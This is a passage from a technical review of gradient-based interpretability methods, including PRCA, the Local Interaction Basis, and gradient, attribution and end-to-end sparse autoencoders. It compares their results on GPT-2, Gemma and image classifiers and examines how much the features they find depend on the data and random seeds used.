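PRCA is slightly ahead of PCA on five sets of classes, always by less than the largest error, and PCA is ahead on cats. This is a much smaller advantage than in patch-flipping. However, the test is not very sensitive, because the students also learn from the large network's final output, and even random subspaces give good results. The study also used an extended PRCA that is partly PCA:

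maximize E[(Uᵀa) · (Uᵀc)] + (1/β) × E[‖Uᵀa‖²] + β × E[‖Uᵀc‖²]

Here a is the activation vector with its average subtracted. PCA maximizes the second term, and as β approaches zero, only this term matters. Including it makes the two methods more alike, so the experiment probably understates how much the original PRCA differs from PCA.

The extra terms are meant to correct a weakness of the original PRCA on tasks with several classes. When the target was the margin between the top two classes, the leading directions mainly served classes with large margins. This is because relevance is measured in units of the output, so a class with a margin of 10 counts ten times as much as a class with a margin of 1. A ResNet18 restricted to these directions could still recognize two of the cat classes, but its accuracy on the others was close to zero. The extended version recovered the network's original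 accuracy with about 100 dimensions.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the next layer

PRCA needs a target such as a class score, and different targets give different directions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) instead look for one set of directions per layer that describes all of the layer's effects on the next one. They want each direction to affect as few directions in the next layer as possible, so that the network breaks up into simpler parts.

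The method works backwards through the network. In the last layer it analyzes, it simply uses PCA. In every earlier layer, it does the following:

1. Subtract the average activations, rotate onto the PCA directions, and drop any direction that hardly varies.
2. Rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1. Together with the first step, this is called whitening.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian, which is the table of derivatives of each of the next layer's new directions with respect to each whitened direction.
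4. Stack the Jacobians of all inputs and find their right singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly a change along each one affects the next layer.
5. Drop directions with no effect, and multiply each remaining direction by its singular value, which measures the strength of the effect.

Whitening matters because a derivative measures the effect of changing a direction by one unit, and one unit may be a small change for one direction and a large change for another. After whitening, one unit is the typical amount that each direction varies.

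Suppose a layer has two neurons, x and y, where x is 3 or −3 and y is 1 or −1, in all four combinations. The next layer computes x + 3y. PCA's first direction is x, because it varies more, and its second is y. Both affect the next layer. Whitening replaces x with x/3, so the next layer's value can be written as 3 × (x/3) + 3 × y. Its derivatives with respect to the two whitened directions are both 3, so the top singular vector is (0.71, 0.71), with a singular value of 4.2. The other direction has a singular value of zero, so the method drops it. The remaining direction is proportional to x + 3y, which is what the next layer computes, so one connection replaces two.

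The Local Interaction Basis also treats constant activity differently from PRCA. In the earlier example with activations (3, 1) and (−3, 1), PRCA picks the second neuron. The Local Interaction Basis would drop both neurons, the first because it has no effect on the output and the second because it never varies. This is reasonable because the output is always 1, so a constant can describe it.

### Results on small networks

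Bushnaq and colleagues compared their directions with PCA directions. To measure how many connections a network needs, they used integrated gradients to score the connections between directions in neighboring layers. They then removed as many as they could, weakest first, while keeping the network's performance almost unchanged. As in patch-flipping, they used attributions only to choose the order and measured the result by the network's actual performance.

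One test used small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113, like a clock with 113 hours. Networks trained on this task usually represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly what the features should be. The results over five training runs were mixed:

- **Irrelevant directions.** In the layer between attention and the MLP (the transformer's two main kinds of component), about 14 of the leading PCA directions seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 for the new method.
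- **One frequency per direction.** The new method found 74 directions that mostly represented a single frequency, and PCA found 68. One run accounts for the whole difference, and without it PCA was slightly ahead, 63 to 61.
- **Number of connections.** The new directions always needed fewer connections across the attention component. Across the MLP, they needed fewer in only three of the five runs.

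Gradients therefore helped the method ignore activity that later layers don't use, but did not reliably make the remaining directions purer. Computing the Jacobians to the final layer instead of the next one made almost no difference in the run with reported figures.

The results were better for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. The new directions needed fewer connections than PCA directions in every layer and every training run. In one network, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

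The method also found one direction per layer that separates animals from vehicles, a distinction that PCA spread over several directions. In the final layer, this direction alone distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.932, close to the network's 0.946. When the researchers replaced the direction's value on each image with the average value for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so later layers do use this direction to tell animals from vehicles. However, these classifiers were simple, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, and they got fewer than half of the images right.

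### Results on language models

In GPT-2 small, the new directions were no easier to interpret than PCA directions. The first four tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA found similar directions. Most of the others that the researchers inspected had no clear meaning. One seemed to respond to the start of last names and brand names, but other texts that activated it didn't fit this description.

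The network also didn't become much simpler. With either set of directions, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the model's loss, which measures its prediction errors, rose by 0.1. The new directions allowed slightly more removals in most MLP layers and some early attention layers, but the differences were noisy.

The new directions did better in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model trained on simple children's stories, where they needed fewer connections than PCA in all the attention and MLP layers. The difference could be due to the model's size or to the amount of data, since the researchers computed the Jacobians from 50,000 texts for TinyStories-1M but only 500 for GPT-2 small. They did not repeat the GPT-2 test with more data because even removing 90% of the connections instead of 80% would have left the network too complicated for their purposes.

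### No more directions than neurons

PCA, PRCA, DRSA and the Local Interaction Basis all give at most as many directions as the layer has neurons. That is too few for a layer in superposition, but enough for a layer whose features are only rotated, where gradients can help find the right axes.

The earlier example, with three features spaced 120 degrees apart in two neurons, has room for only two perpendicular axes. If one axis points along feature A, then B and C must share the other, one with a positive value and one with a negative value. Gradients can show which features matter to a particular class, so PRCA might still find A's direction if the class depends only on A. But if the class depends on both A and B, no two perpendicular axes can match both directions.

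Some later methods, including *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), relax the requirement that directions be at right angles. This allows a closer match to features like A and B, but superposition also requires more directions than the layer has dimensions, which an overcomplete dictionary provides. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method failed on language models because it lacked these extra directions, and they propose extending it to overcomplete sets.

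## What happens when dictionary learning is given gradients?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the usual tool for dictionary learning, which describes a layer using more directions than it has neurons. They normally learn from activations alone, but in 2024 researchers proposed three ways to add gradients. One puts attributions into the SAE's training objective, another uses gradients to choose which latents can be active, and a third trains the SAE to preserve the network's output.

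### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector a into a long list of latent values z, and a decoder, which turns those values into an approximation â of the original vector:

z = ReLU(E a + b)

â = D z + c

E and D are learned weight matrices, and b and c are learned constants. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, and the columns form the dictionary. A polysemantic neuron should have a large weight in several of these directions.

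The earlier example of three features in two neurons, with directions 120 degrees apart, had no solution with perpendicular axes. An SAE with three latents can represent all three. If feature B is present with strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, 1.74). If the encoder uses the same readout as before, only B's latent is active, with a value of 2. The decoder multiplies B's direction by 2, which recovers (−1, 1.74).

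Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

averaged over many inputs. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every active latent. Without it, a dictionary larger than the layer could copy the activations perfectly using directions that mean nothing.

The penalty also makes latents too weak, an effect known as shrinkage. If a feature has strength 3 and one latent with value z matches its direction exactly, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent's value is 2.5 instead of 3. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest latent values for each input, with the rest set to zero. JumpReLU SAEs give each latent its own threshold and set values below it to zero.

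Latents can also die, meaning that they stop activating altogether. A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets little or no training signal that could revive it. According to Shi and colleagues, up to 90% of the latents in large TopK dictionaries die without countermeasures, but better starting weights and an extra loss term together held the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents.

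### Why reconstruction favors large activity

Reconstruction error depends on how strong a feature is and how often it occurs, but not on what the network does with it. Suppose a language model's layer has two features with perpendicular directions, and an SAE has only one latent left to spend on them:

| | Formatting | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens where present | 20% | 5% |
| Strength when present | 5 | 1 |
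| Average squared error if left out | 0.2 × 5² = 5 | 0.05 × 1² = 0.05 |
| Change in the model's loss per unit of strength | 0.01 | 2 |
| Average change in the model's loss if left out | 0.2 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.01 | 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 0.1 |

The SAE uses its latent for formatting rather than negation because leaving out formatting increases the reconstruction error 100 times as much. But leaving out negation changes the model's predictions ten times as much as leaving out formatting does.

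This matters because dictionaries don't have room for every feature, and even a larger dictionary often divides a feature it already has into narrower versions, which researchers call feature splitting. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, point out that in the extreme case each data point could get its own latent. An SAE can therefore keep reducing its reconstruction error by describing the dataset in more detail, without finding the smaller features that the network relies on.

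### Putting attributions into the loss

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal notes from the company's interpretability team, proposes attribution dictionary learning. The method is based on the idea that a feature both represents something about the input and acts on the output. A good dictionary should therefore be sparse in both roles, with few latents active on a given input and few responsible for the effect on the output.

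The proposal measures the effect of latent i by its downstream attribution, zᵢ × (dᵢ · g), where dᵢ is the latent's direction and g is the gradient of the language model's loss with respect to the layer's activations. It adds two terms to the SAE's loss:

‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ| + α Σ |zᵢ × (dᵢ · g)| + β |(a − â) · g|

The α term penalizes attribution spread over many latents. On its own, it would encourage the SAE to use latents that have no effect, because that is the easiest way to reduce the penalty. The β term counters this by penalizing the part of the effect that the reconstruction misses. In the example, ignoring the sparsity terms, leaving out formatting costs 5 + 0.01β per token and leaving out negation costs 0.05 + 0.1β, so training would favor keeping negation once β is above 55.

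However, the β term adds up the missed effects before taking the absolute value, so they can cancel. If the SAE leaves out one feature that raises the loss by 2 and another that lowers it by 2 on the same token, the term is zero.

All this takes fairly little computation. Researchers can run the language model forward and backward once, store g next to each activation vector, and get every latent's derivative by multiplying g by the dictionary. Training the SAE then needs no further backward passes through the language model.

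Anthropic briefly tried the new loss on a one-layer transformer. The resulting features looked about as good as ordinary ones at first glance, but the team stressed that this was not conclusive. A one-layer model is also a weak test because it does little computation after any point where one could insert a dictionary.

The same notes give preliminary evidence that ordinary SAEs already do fairly well. Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, trained one on a four-layer transformer, then zeroed or doubled individual latents and measured how much the model's loss rose. It rose significantly more than it did for comparison changes with similar statistics, which suggests that directions found from activations alone are often directions the model uses. If so, gradients can help only with the features that ordinary SAEs miss or represent badly.

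### Using gradients to choose the active latents

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) first tested whether the size of a change to the activations predicts its effect. The researchers added random changes to activations in GPT-2 and recorded the change in the model's loss. The size of a change correlated only weakly with its effect, which could differ by a factor of up to 1,000 depending on direction. The gradient's estimate of the effect generally correlated better with the actual change in loss, especially in later layers and for small changes. Since the errors that SAEs make are fairly small by this standard, the researchers concluded that gradients could be useful in training.

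Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE with a different rule for which latents stay active. An ordinary TopK SAE ranks latents by value. A gradient SAE ranks them by

zᵢ + β × zᵢ × |dᵢ · g|

and keeps the top K. The second term is the size of the latent's attribution, whether it raises or lowers the loss. The ranking only decides which latents survive, and the survivors keep their original values.

For example, a token might have formatting at strength 5 and negation at strength 1, with K = 1 and the derivatives from the table. With β = 0, formatting scores 5 and negation scores 1, so formatting is selected. With β = 10, formatting scores 5 + 10 × 5 × 0.01 = 5.5 and negation scores 1 + 10 × 1 × 2 = 21, so negation is selected and the decoder receives its original value of 1.

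The training loss is still the reconstruction error. Gradients influence the dictionary indirectly, because only the surviving latents are used in the reconstruction and updated from it. The SAE therefore has to rebuild activations using directions with a large estimated effect. Putting gradients into the loss itself reportedly tended to make training unstable and compute-intensive.

The main experiments used layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with β set to 100,000. The derivatives along latent directions were tiny, averaging roughly 0.00002 to 0.00003, so even with this β, the gradient term for a typical latent is only two or three times as large as the activation term, and both affect the ranking. When β was too large, the reconstruction and the model's predictions both got worse.

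### What gradient SAEs improved

Gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as TopK SAEs. Putting their reconstructions into the model raised its loss slightly less than TopK reconstructions did, particularly with more active latents. This advantage also held in larger versions of GPT-2.

Fewer latents were dead. The comparison below includes end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output:

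| Active latents per token | Gradient SAE | TopK SAE | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% dead | 81% dead | 68% dead |
| 32 | 34% dead | 43% dead | 29% dead |
| 64 | 19% dead | 26% dead | 16% dead |

Olmo and colleagues write that their method has fewer dead latents than other architectures, but these figures support that claim only in comparison with TopK. They also counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive for five batches in a row, so some of these latents may just activate rarely.

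The largest difference was in steering. The researchers multiplied each latent's direction by the model's output weights to find the tokens it points to most strongly. They then added the direction to the activations and measured how much more probable those tokens became. On average, the increase was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and unrelated tokens gained less.

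Gradient SAEs had a higher average because fewer of their latents had almost no effect on their associated tokens. The most effective latents were about equally strong in both kinds of SAE, so a researcher who needs one strong steering direction might find it in an ordinary SAE too. The test measures only effects on associated tokens. It could miss a direction that changes how later layers process a sentence, because such a direction may not point to any particular tokens.

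Latents from gradient SAEs steered the model more strongly and were about as interpretable as those from TopK SAEs. Three people rated the interpretability of 384 latents without knowing which method had produced them. The typical gradient SAE latent was active on 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK, but gradient SAEs also had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens. The directions of gradient SAE latents were more similar to one another, especially among latents with a large effect on the loss. The researchers suspect that gradient SAEs use more latents for influential directions, but could not tell whether this makes feature splitting worse.

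### The price of needing a gradient

An ordinary SAE can compute its latents as soon as the language model has processed a token. A gradient SAE also needs the derivative of the loss to select its latents, so every use requires running the rest of the model forward and then backward. Olmo and colleagues found no significant overhead in practice on GPT-2 models, but these are very small by current standards.

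Another problem, which faster computers would not solve, is that the gradient depends on text that comes after the activations being explained, because a language model's loss measures how well it predicted the actual next token. The same sentence, with the same activations, can therefore get different active latents depending on how it continues. While the model is generating text, the next token does not exist yet, so this gradient cannot be computed. And if the model is nearly certain of the next token and turns out to be right, the gradient is close to zero and the choice of latents reverts to an ordinary TopK.

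This makes it less clear what the latents describe. An active latent in an ordinary SAE describes the activation vector, while one in a gradient SAE also describes how much that part of the vector mattered for one particular continuation. This may be fine for analyzing a known text, but it is awkward for monitoring a model as it runs.

### Training on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs use gradients only during training. Braun and colleagues replace a layer's activations with the SAE's output, run the rest of the language model, and compare its predictions with the original ones. The loss is

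KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ |zᵢ|

where y is the original probability distribution over the next token and ŷ is the distribution after the replacement. KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. The gradient of this loss passes back through the later layers and into the SAE, while the language model itself stays fixed. Once training is finished, the encoder works like any other and needs no gradient. Because the target is the model's whole prediction rather than the correct next token, the method also doesn't need to know how the text continues.

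In the example, this loss would favor negation over formatting, since leaving out negation changes the output more. Shi and colleagues describe a similar real case in one layer of GPT-2 small, where an ordinary SAE had 593 latents around a single direction along which activations vary widely, while an end-to-end SAE had two. Replacing that direction's values with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output, except on the first token.

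Braun and colleagues also trained a second version, which adds the reconstruction error at all the later layers to the loss. They compared both versions with ordinary SAEs that caused a similar increase in the model's loss:

| Layer of GPT-2 small | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end | End-to-end, later layers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.5 active latents | 33.4 | 36.2 |
| 6 | 69.4 active latents | 27.5 | 36.8 |
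| 10 | 162.7 active latents | 62.3 | 70.2 |

For the same increase in loss, the end-to-end SAEs needed at most about half as many active latents per token as the ordinary SAEs. They also used fewer different latents over the whole dataset. With the same number of active latents in layer 6, they caused less than 45% of the loss increase that the ordinary SAEs did. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the ordinary SAEs a larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably narrow the difference.

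We should expect much of this improvement, because the end-to-end SAEs are trained to minimize something close to the loss increase. The researchers defend the choice by arguing that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the latents are better units.

Results were less decisive on tests that the training did not target. With equal numbers of active latents, automated interpretability scores did not differ between ordinary SAEs and end-to-end SAEs that also matched later layers. At equal loss, the end-to-end SAEs scored higher in layers 2 and 6 but not in layer 10. Braun and colleagues also tried subject-verb agreement tasks, but the results were inconclusive. Human raters in the study of gradient SAEs found end-to-end latents slightly less interpretable than the others, although that study used a TopK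 version that did not match later layers.

### The same output by another route

The more serious objection is that an SAE can preserve the network's output without preserving how the network computes it. Suppose the next layer has two neurons with values 2 and 1, and the output depends only on their sum. An SAE that had to reproduce both values might need two latents. If it only has to preserve the output, it can use a single latent that sets the neurons to 3 and 0, or to 1.5 and 1.5. Either pair gives the correct sum but differs from the values the network computed.

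The example also shows why such an SAE may be unstable. If several solutions match the output equally well and use the same number of latents, which one training reaches can depend on the random starting weights.

Braun and colleagues observed both problems. The plain end-to-end SAEs had much larger errors at every later layer than ordinary SAEs, even though the final predictions were similar, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. Training the SAEs to match the later layers' activations as well largely solved both problems. In the example, this would require the next layer's values to return to 2 and 1. In GPT-2 small, the errors at later layers became nearly as small as with ordinary SAEs, and different seeds gave similar latents.

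That version is therefore the stronger evidence for end-to-end training, since it keeps most of the gain in sparsity. But it also brings back some of the bias towards large activity, because it matches later activations, which contain things the output doesn't depend on. Ordinary SAEs are not a perfectly stable reference either, since *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that their most important latents can be among the less reproducible ones when a single component holds nearly all the variance.

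Another concern is that end-to-end latents seem to influence the output less than ordinary latents when researchers change them one at a time, as Olmo and colleagues note. One proposed explanation is that end-to-end SAEs produce activation vectors unlike any that the model normally computes. Such vectors might give the right output through the latents' combined effect, even if no latent has a strong effect alone.

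### Most of the gain from a short finetune

Full end-to-end training is expensive for reasons that go beyond the backward pass. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, counts the cost of obtaining activations for six SAEs at a middle layer:

- Ordinary training needs one forward pass. Comparing outputs takes two forward passes and a backward pass, which costs about four times as much.
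- Ordinary training can stop the language model halfway, at the layer of interest. End-to-end training has to run all of it, which doubles the cost.
- All six ordinary SAEs can learn from the same activations, but each end-to-end SAE needs its own runs, which multiplies the cost by six.

Together these make collecting activations take up to 48 times as much compute. End-to-end training also can't shuffle activations from different texts, because the later layers need each text in order. Other work has found that shuffling improves SAEs.

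Karvonen's alternative is to train an ordinary SAE and finetune it on outputs at the very end. The finetuning loss is

½ × (‖a − â‖² + α × KL)

where α is recalculated for every batch so that both terms have the same size. This lasts for 25 million tokens, compared with the hundreds of millions or billions in a typical training run. It removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase that the SAE had caused.

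In Gemma-2-2B, which is much larger than GPT-2 small, the finetuned SAEs matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 and 160 active latents, but did worse with 20. With 160 active latents, even SAEs with no output-based training did about as well as full end-to-end SAEs. The end-to-end training in this comparison included the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, so the comparison doesn't directly test either of Braun and colleagues' versions.

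The finetuning results suggest that much of the earlier improvement in loss came from correcting a shared error in the reconstruction, rather than from discovering features that ordinary SAEs had missed. Karvonen tried several other repairs, including small adjustments to the language model and an added linear layer after the SAE. Each reduced the loss, but combining them with finetuning helped little more, so the repairs and finetuning probably correct the same error. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weights also captured more than half of the benefit of changing all of them, and such an adjustment can't give tens of thousands of latents new and unrelated directions.

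Karvonen also used SAEBench, a set of tests. One checks whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about a city without altering others. Full end-to-end SAEs scored notably lower than ordinary ones on several of these tests, despite having a similar effect on the model's loss. Brief finetuning improved some scores of ReLU SAEs and lowered others. The changes were smaller and less consistent for TopK SAEs.

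Karvonen's first explanation is the lack of shuffling. Larger batches, which should reduce this problem, made little difference to finetuning, but Karvonen did not repeat that check for full end-to-end training. End-to-end latents may also be more faithful to a tangled computation, while latents score higher on SAEBench if they match human concepts. The tests cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, directions that better preserve the output are not necessarily cleaner or easier to use.

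### Working backwards through the layers

A later method keeps the output as the final target but avoids most of the computation. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains one dictionary per layer, starting at the end of the language model. The last dictionary is trained to reproduce the model's output distribution, and each earlier one is trained to predict the next dictionary's latents, including how active they are.

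The Local Interaction Basis also works backwards and chooses directions by their effect on the next layer. But these dictionaries have 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions, so they can have more than one direction per neuron. Each dictionary's target comes from the next dictionary, so training needs no backward pass through the language model's layers. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for ordinary SAEs, and well under half as long as end-to-end training.

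Kaneko and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B. Latents in neighboring layers corresponded more closely than with the other methods, which included ordinary and end-to-end SAEs. They caution that this result partly reflects what the training rewards, so they rely mainly on separate tests that change or remove latents. A close correspondence helps researchers follow a feature from layer to layer, but it doesn't show that the feature has a single meaning.

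### What researchers train now

None of these methods has displaced training on activations alone. The clearest evidence is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for other researchers. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion parameters. The team trained the SAEs to minimize reconstruction error, then finetuned only "a select few" on the model's output, using a variant of Karvonen's method. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses reconstruction error, plus a sparsity term, as its loss.

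An obvious reason to keep using activation-based SAEs is that they take less compute to train, since they can reuse stored data and need only part of the language model. The evidence for switching to gradient-based methods is also modest. End-to-end training clearly preserves the output with fewer active latents, but it has no consistent advantage in interpretability, and a short finetune achieves much of the same benefit. Gradient SAEs have a larger reported advantage in steering, but the evidence comes from GPT-2 models and from a test limited to directly associated tokens.

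Researchers can also leave SAE training unchanged and use gradients afterwards to choose which latents to study or change. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) both do this. This approach cannot recover a feature that the dictionary lacks, but it works with existing SAEs.

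## How much do the results depend on the inputs used?

All the methods described so far find directions using a particular set of inputs, and different inputs could lead to different directions. Researchers choose the inputs, which contain things unrelated to the neuron under study. Attributions also depend on the inputs in another way, because a gradient only describes how the network behaves close to the inputs where researchers compute it.

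### What the reference images leave out

O'Mahony et al. and Dreyer et al. both represent a neuron by its reference images, the 100 images that activate it most. If a feature is missing from these images, neither clustering nor a backward pass can recover it.

More data helps with a rare feature only if the number of reference images grows too. O'Mahony and colleagues, for example, used only about a tenth of ImageNet and discarded the net-like pattern for neuron 35 because only three of its 100 reference images showed it. If they had used the full dataset but still kept 100 images, nets would probably have made up about three of them again.

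More data can hide a feature that activates the neuron weakly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 8 to 10 for photographs of apples and 5 to 7 for photographs of nets. In a dataset with 60 apple photographs and 200 net photographs, the 100 photographs with the highest activations include all 60 apples and 40 nets. A dataset ten times as large has 600 apple photographs, so the top 100 are all apples and the neuron seems to have a single meaning.

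The results also depend on how researchers rank the images. O'Mahony and colleagues use a neuron's average over the whole image, while Dreyer and colleagues use its maximum. If an image has 64 positions and the neuron has a value of 10 at one of them and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.16. An image where the neuron has a value of 1 everywhere has a higher average but a lower maximum. PURE's reference images are therefore more likely to include small objects. Dreyer and colleagues compared both kinds of clustering on the same images, so their results don't show how much the ranking method matters.

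*DUNE* reduces the problem by collecting far more places, though these are still the places where the neuron is most active. In its main DINOv2 experiment, a concept needed to make up only 0.25% of these places, compared with 5% of the images for O'Mahony and colleagues.

### The same concept in another dataset

An activation-based direction can change with the dataset even if the neuron's behavior doesn't, because activations also reflect things that don't affect the neuron, like the sky in the earlier example.

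The earlier apple cluster had an average of (2, 3, 0, 6), where the last entry was daylight. If another researcher collects apple photographs taken mostly indoors, the average might be (2, 3, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is only 0.73, although both describe apples. Subtracting each dataset's general average would correct this. The correction is unnecessary for upstream attributions if the neuron has no weight on daylight in the layer below.

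Attributions still depend on how often each of the things that drive the neuron appears in the dataset. If a neuron uses color to detect apples, a dataset of mostly red apples will give different attributions from a dataset of mostly green ones.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose one neuron responds to apples and another to leaves, and every photograph in the dataset shows both, with the same strength s. The activation vectors (s, s) then all lie on a single line, so they are consistent with either one feature, with direction (0.71, 0.71), or two, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). An SAE with a sparsity penalty would learn the single direction, because the penalty is smaller for one latent with a value of 1.41s than for two latents with a value of s each. It would learn this direction even if the network used apples and leaves for different purposes.

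The later weights can reveal such a difference. If a class score is 3 × apples − 1 × leaves and both neurons have activation s on every photograph, the score is always 2s, the same as apples + leaves would give. The gradient is (3, −1), which shows that the network treats the two neurons differently. If the score were apples + leaves, the gradient would be (1, 1), which gives no reason to separate them.

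Clustering upstream attributions doesn't solve the problem. If a neuron has weights of 2 for apples and 1 for leaves, its attribution vector is (2s, s) on every photograph. These vectors all point in the same direction, so they don't form separate groups for apples and leaves.

Even when a gradient separates two features, the difference may be an accident. If apples and leaves also always occurred together in the network's training data, 3 × apples − 1 × leaves and apples + leaves would fit that data equally well. The gradient then describes how the network would react to an apple without leaves, a case it was never trained on. It is better, where possible, to collect photographs that show one without the other.

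### Gradients describe the inputs they come from

Gradients can also miss effects that appear only at activations outside the observed range. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(n − 5), where n is an earlier neuron's activation, and n never exceeds 4 on the collected inputs. The gradient is zero on all of them, so n seems to have no effect on the later neuron. On a new input where n is 8, the later neuron outputs 3.

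The upstream scores in *DUNE* largely avoid this problem because they cross only one linear step, while downstream scores, such as those in PRCA, usually cross several nonlinear layers.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the effects of connections between components of GPT-2 small vary between inputs. They used simple tasks, such as predicting a year later than the one in the prompt. For each prompt, they replaced the value that a connection carries with its value on an altered prompt, and recorded the change in the output. The standard deviation of this exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effect from gradients instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A connection's effect therefore does vary between inputs, but estimating it from gradients makes the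 variation larger relative to the mean.

### Same data, different latents

SAEs learn from millions of ordinary inputs rather than one neuron's reference images, but they can learn different latents even from identical inputs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

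The latents of two SAEs were paired so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

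Even with nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Latents that rarely activate were the least likely to be shared, which suggests that rare features are a problem for SAEs too. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents, while longer training increased sharing. Sharing was higher among ReLU SAEs than among TopK SAEs with similar sparsity.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss features that another SAE finds in the same data.

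In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found more agreement. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their explanations more often mentioned fragments of words. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

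The unstable directions differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace. The SAEs had apparently divided this subspace up differently, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same result with artificial data whose true features they knew. When these features lay in a low-dimensional subspace, the SAEs recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

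To get more stable latents, the researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.

### Five million tokens or 500 million

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared latent. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens.

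| Training tokens | ReLU latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE | BatchTopK latents shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 41.1% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 47.3% | 28.9% |

The SAEs trained on 25 or 50 million tokens generally preserved the model's predictions about as well as those trained on 500 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the same latents it would find with more data.

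These percentages don't isolate the effect of data, however. Paulo and Belrose's results suggest that two SAEs with different seeds would share only some of their latents even if both were trained on all 500 million tokens, and the main comparison doesn't include such a pair. The small and large runs may also have started from the same weights, in which case independent runs might agree even less. In two of the paper's three example matched pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

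Shorter training could also explain some of the low agreement. The paper describes the number of training steps as fixed, but says that training used each selected activation only once. With batches of 2,048, one pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass over 500 million takes about 244,000.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested which activations to keep. Random sampling preserved the model's predictions better than a method that picked activations far apart. But the samples from the second method gave latents with better automatic explanations in 79% of comparisons. These samples contained unusually large activations, whose average length was 29% above normal in the 5-million-token sample from Gemma-2-2B.

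The paper proves that an SAE trained on a sample and one trained on the full data will converge to the same latents as the data grows, but only if training gets close to the best possible solution and there is a single best dictionary. If several dictionaries fit equally well, more data of the same kind can't determine which is right.

### A few huge activations can distort the ranking

Some tokens, often the first in a text, produce enormous activations in a few neurons of a language model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that these activations can put up to 99.9% of a layer's variance along a single direction, which SAEs can reconstruct in many ways.

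Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and its strength is 10. One latent with that direction and a value of 10 rebuilds it exactly. Two latents with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with a value of 10, also rebuild it because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training does not favor the single latent if both solutions stay within the limit on active latents, and SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different combinations.

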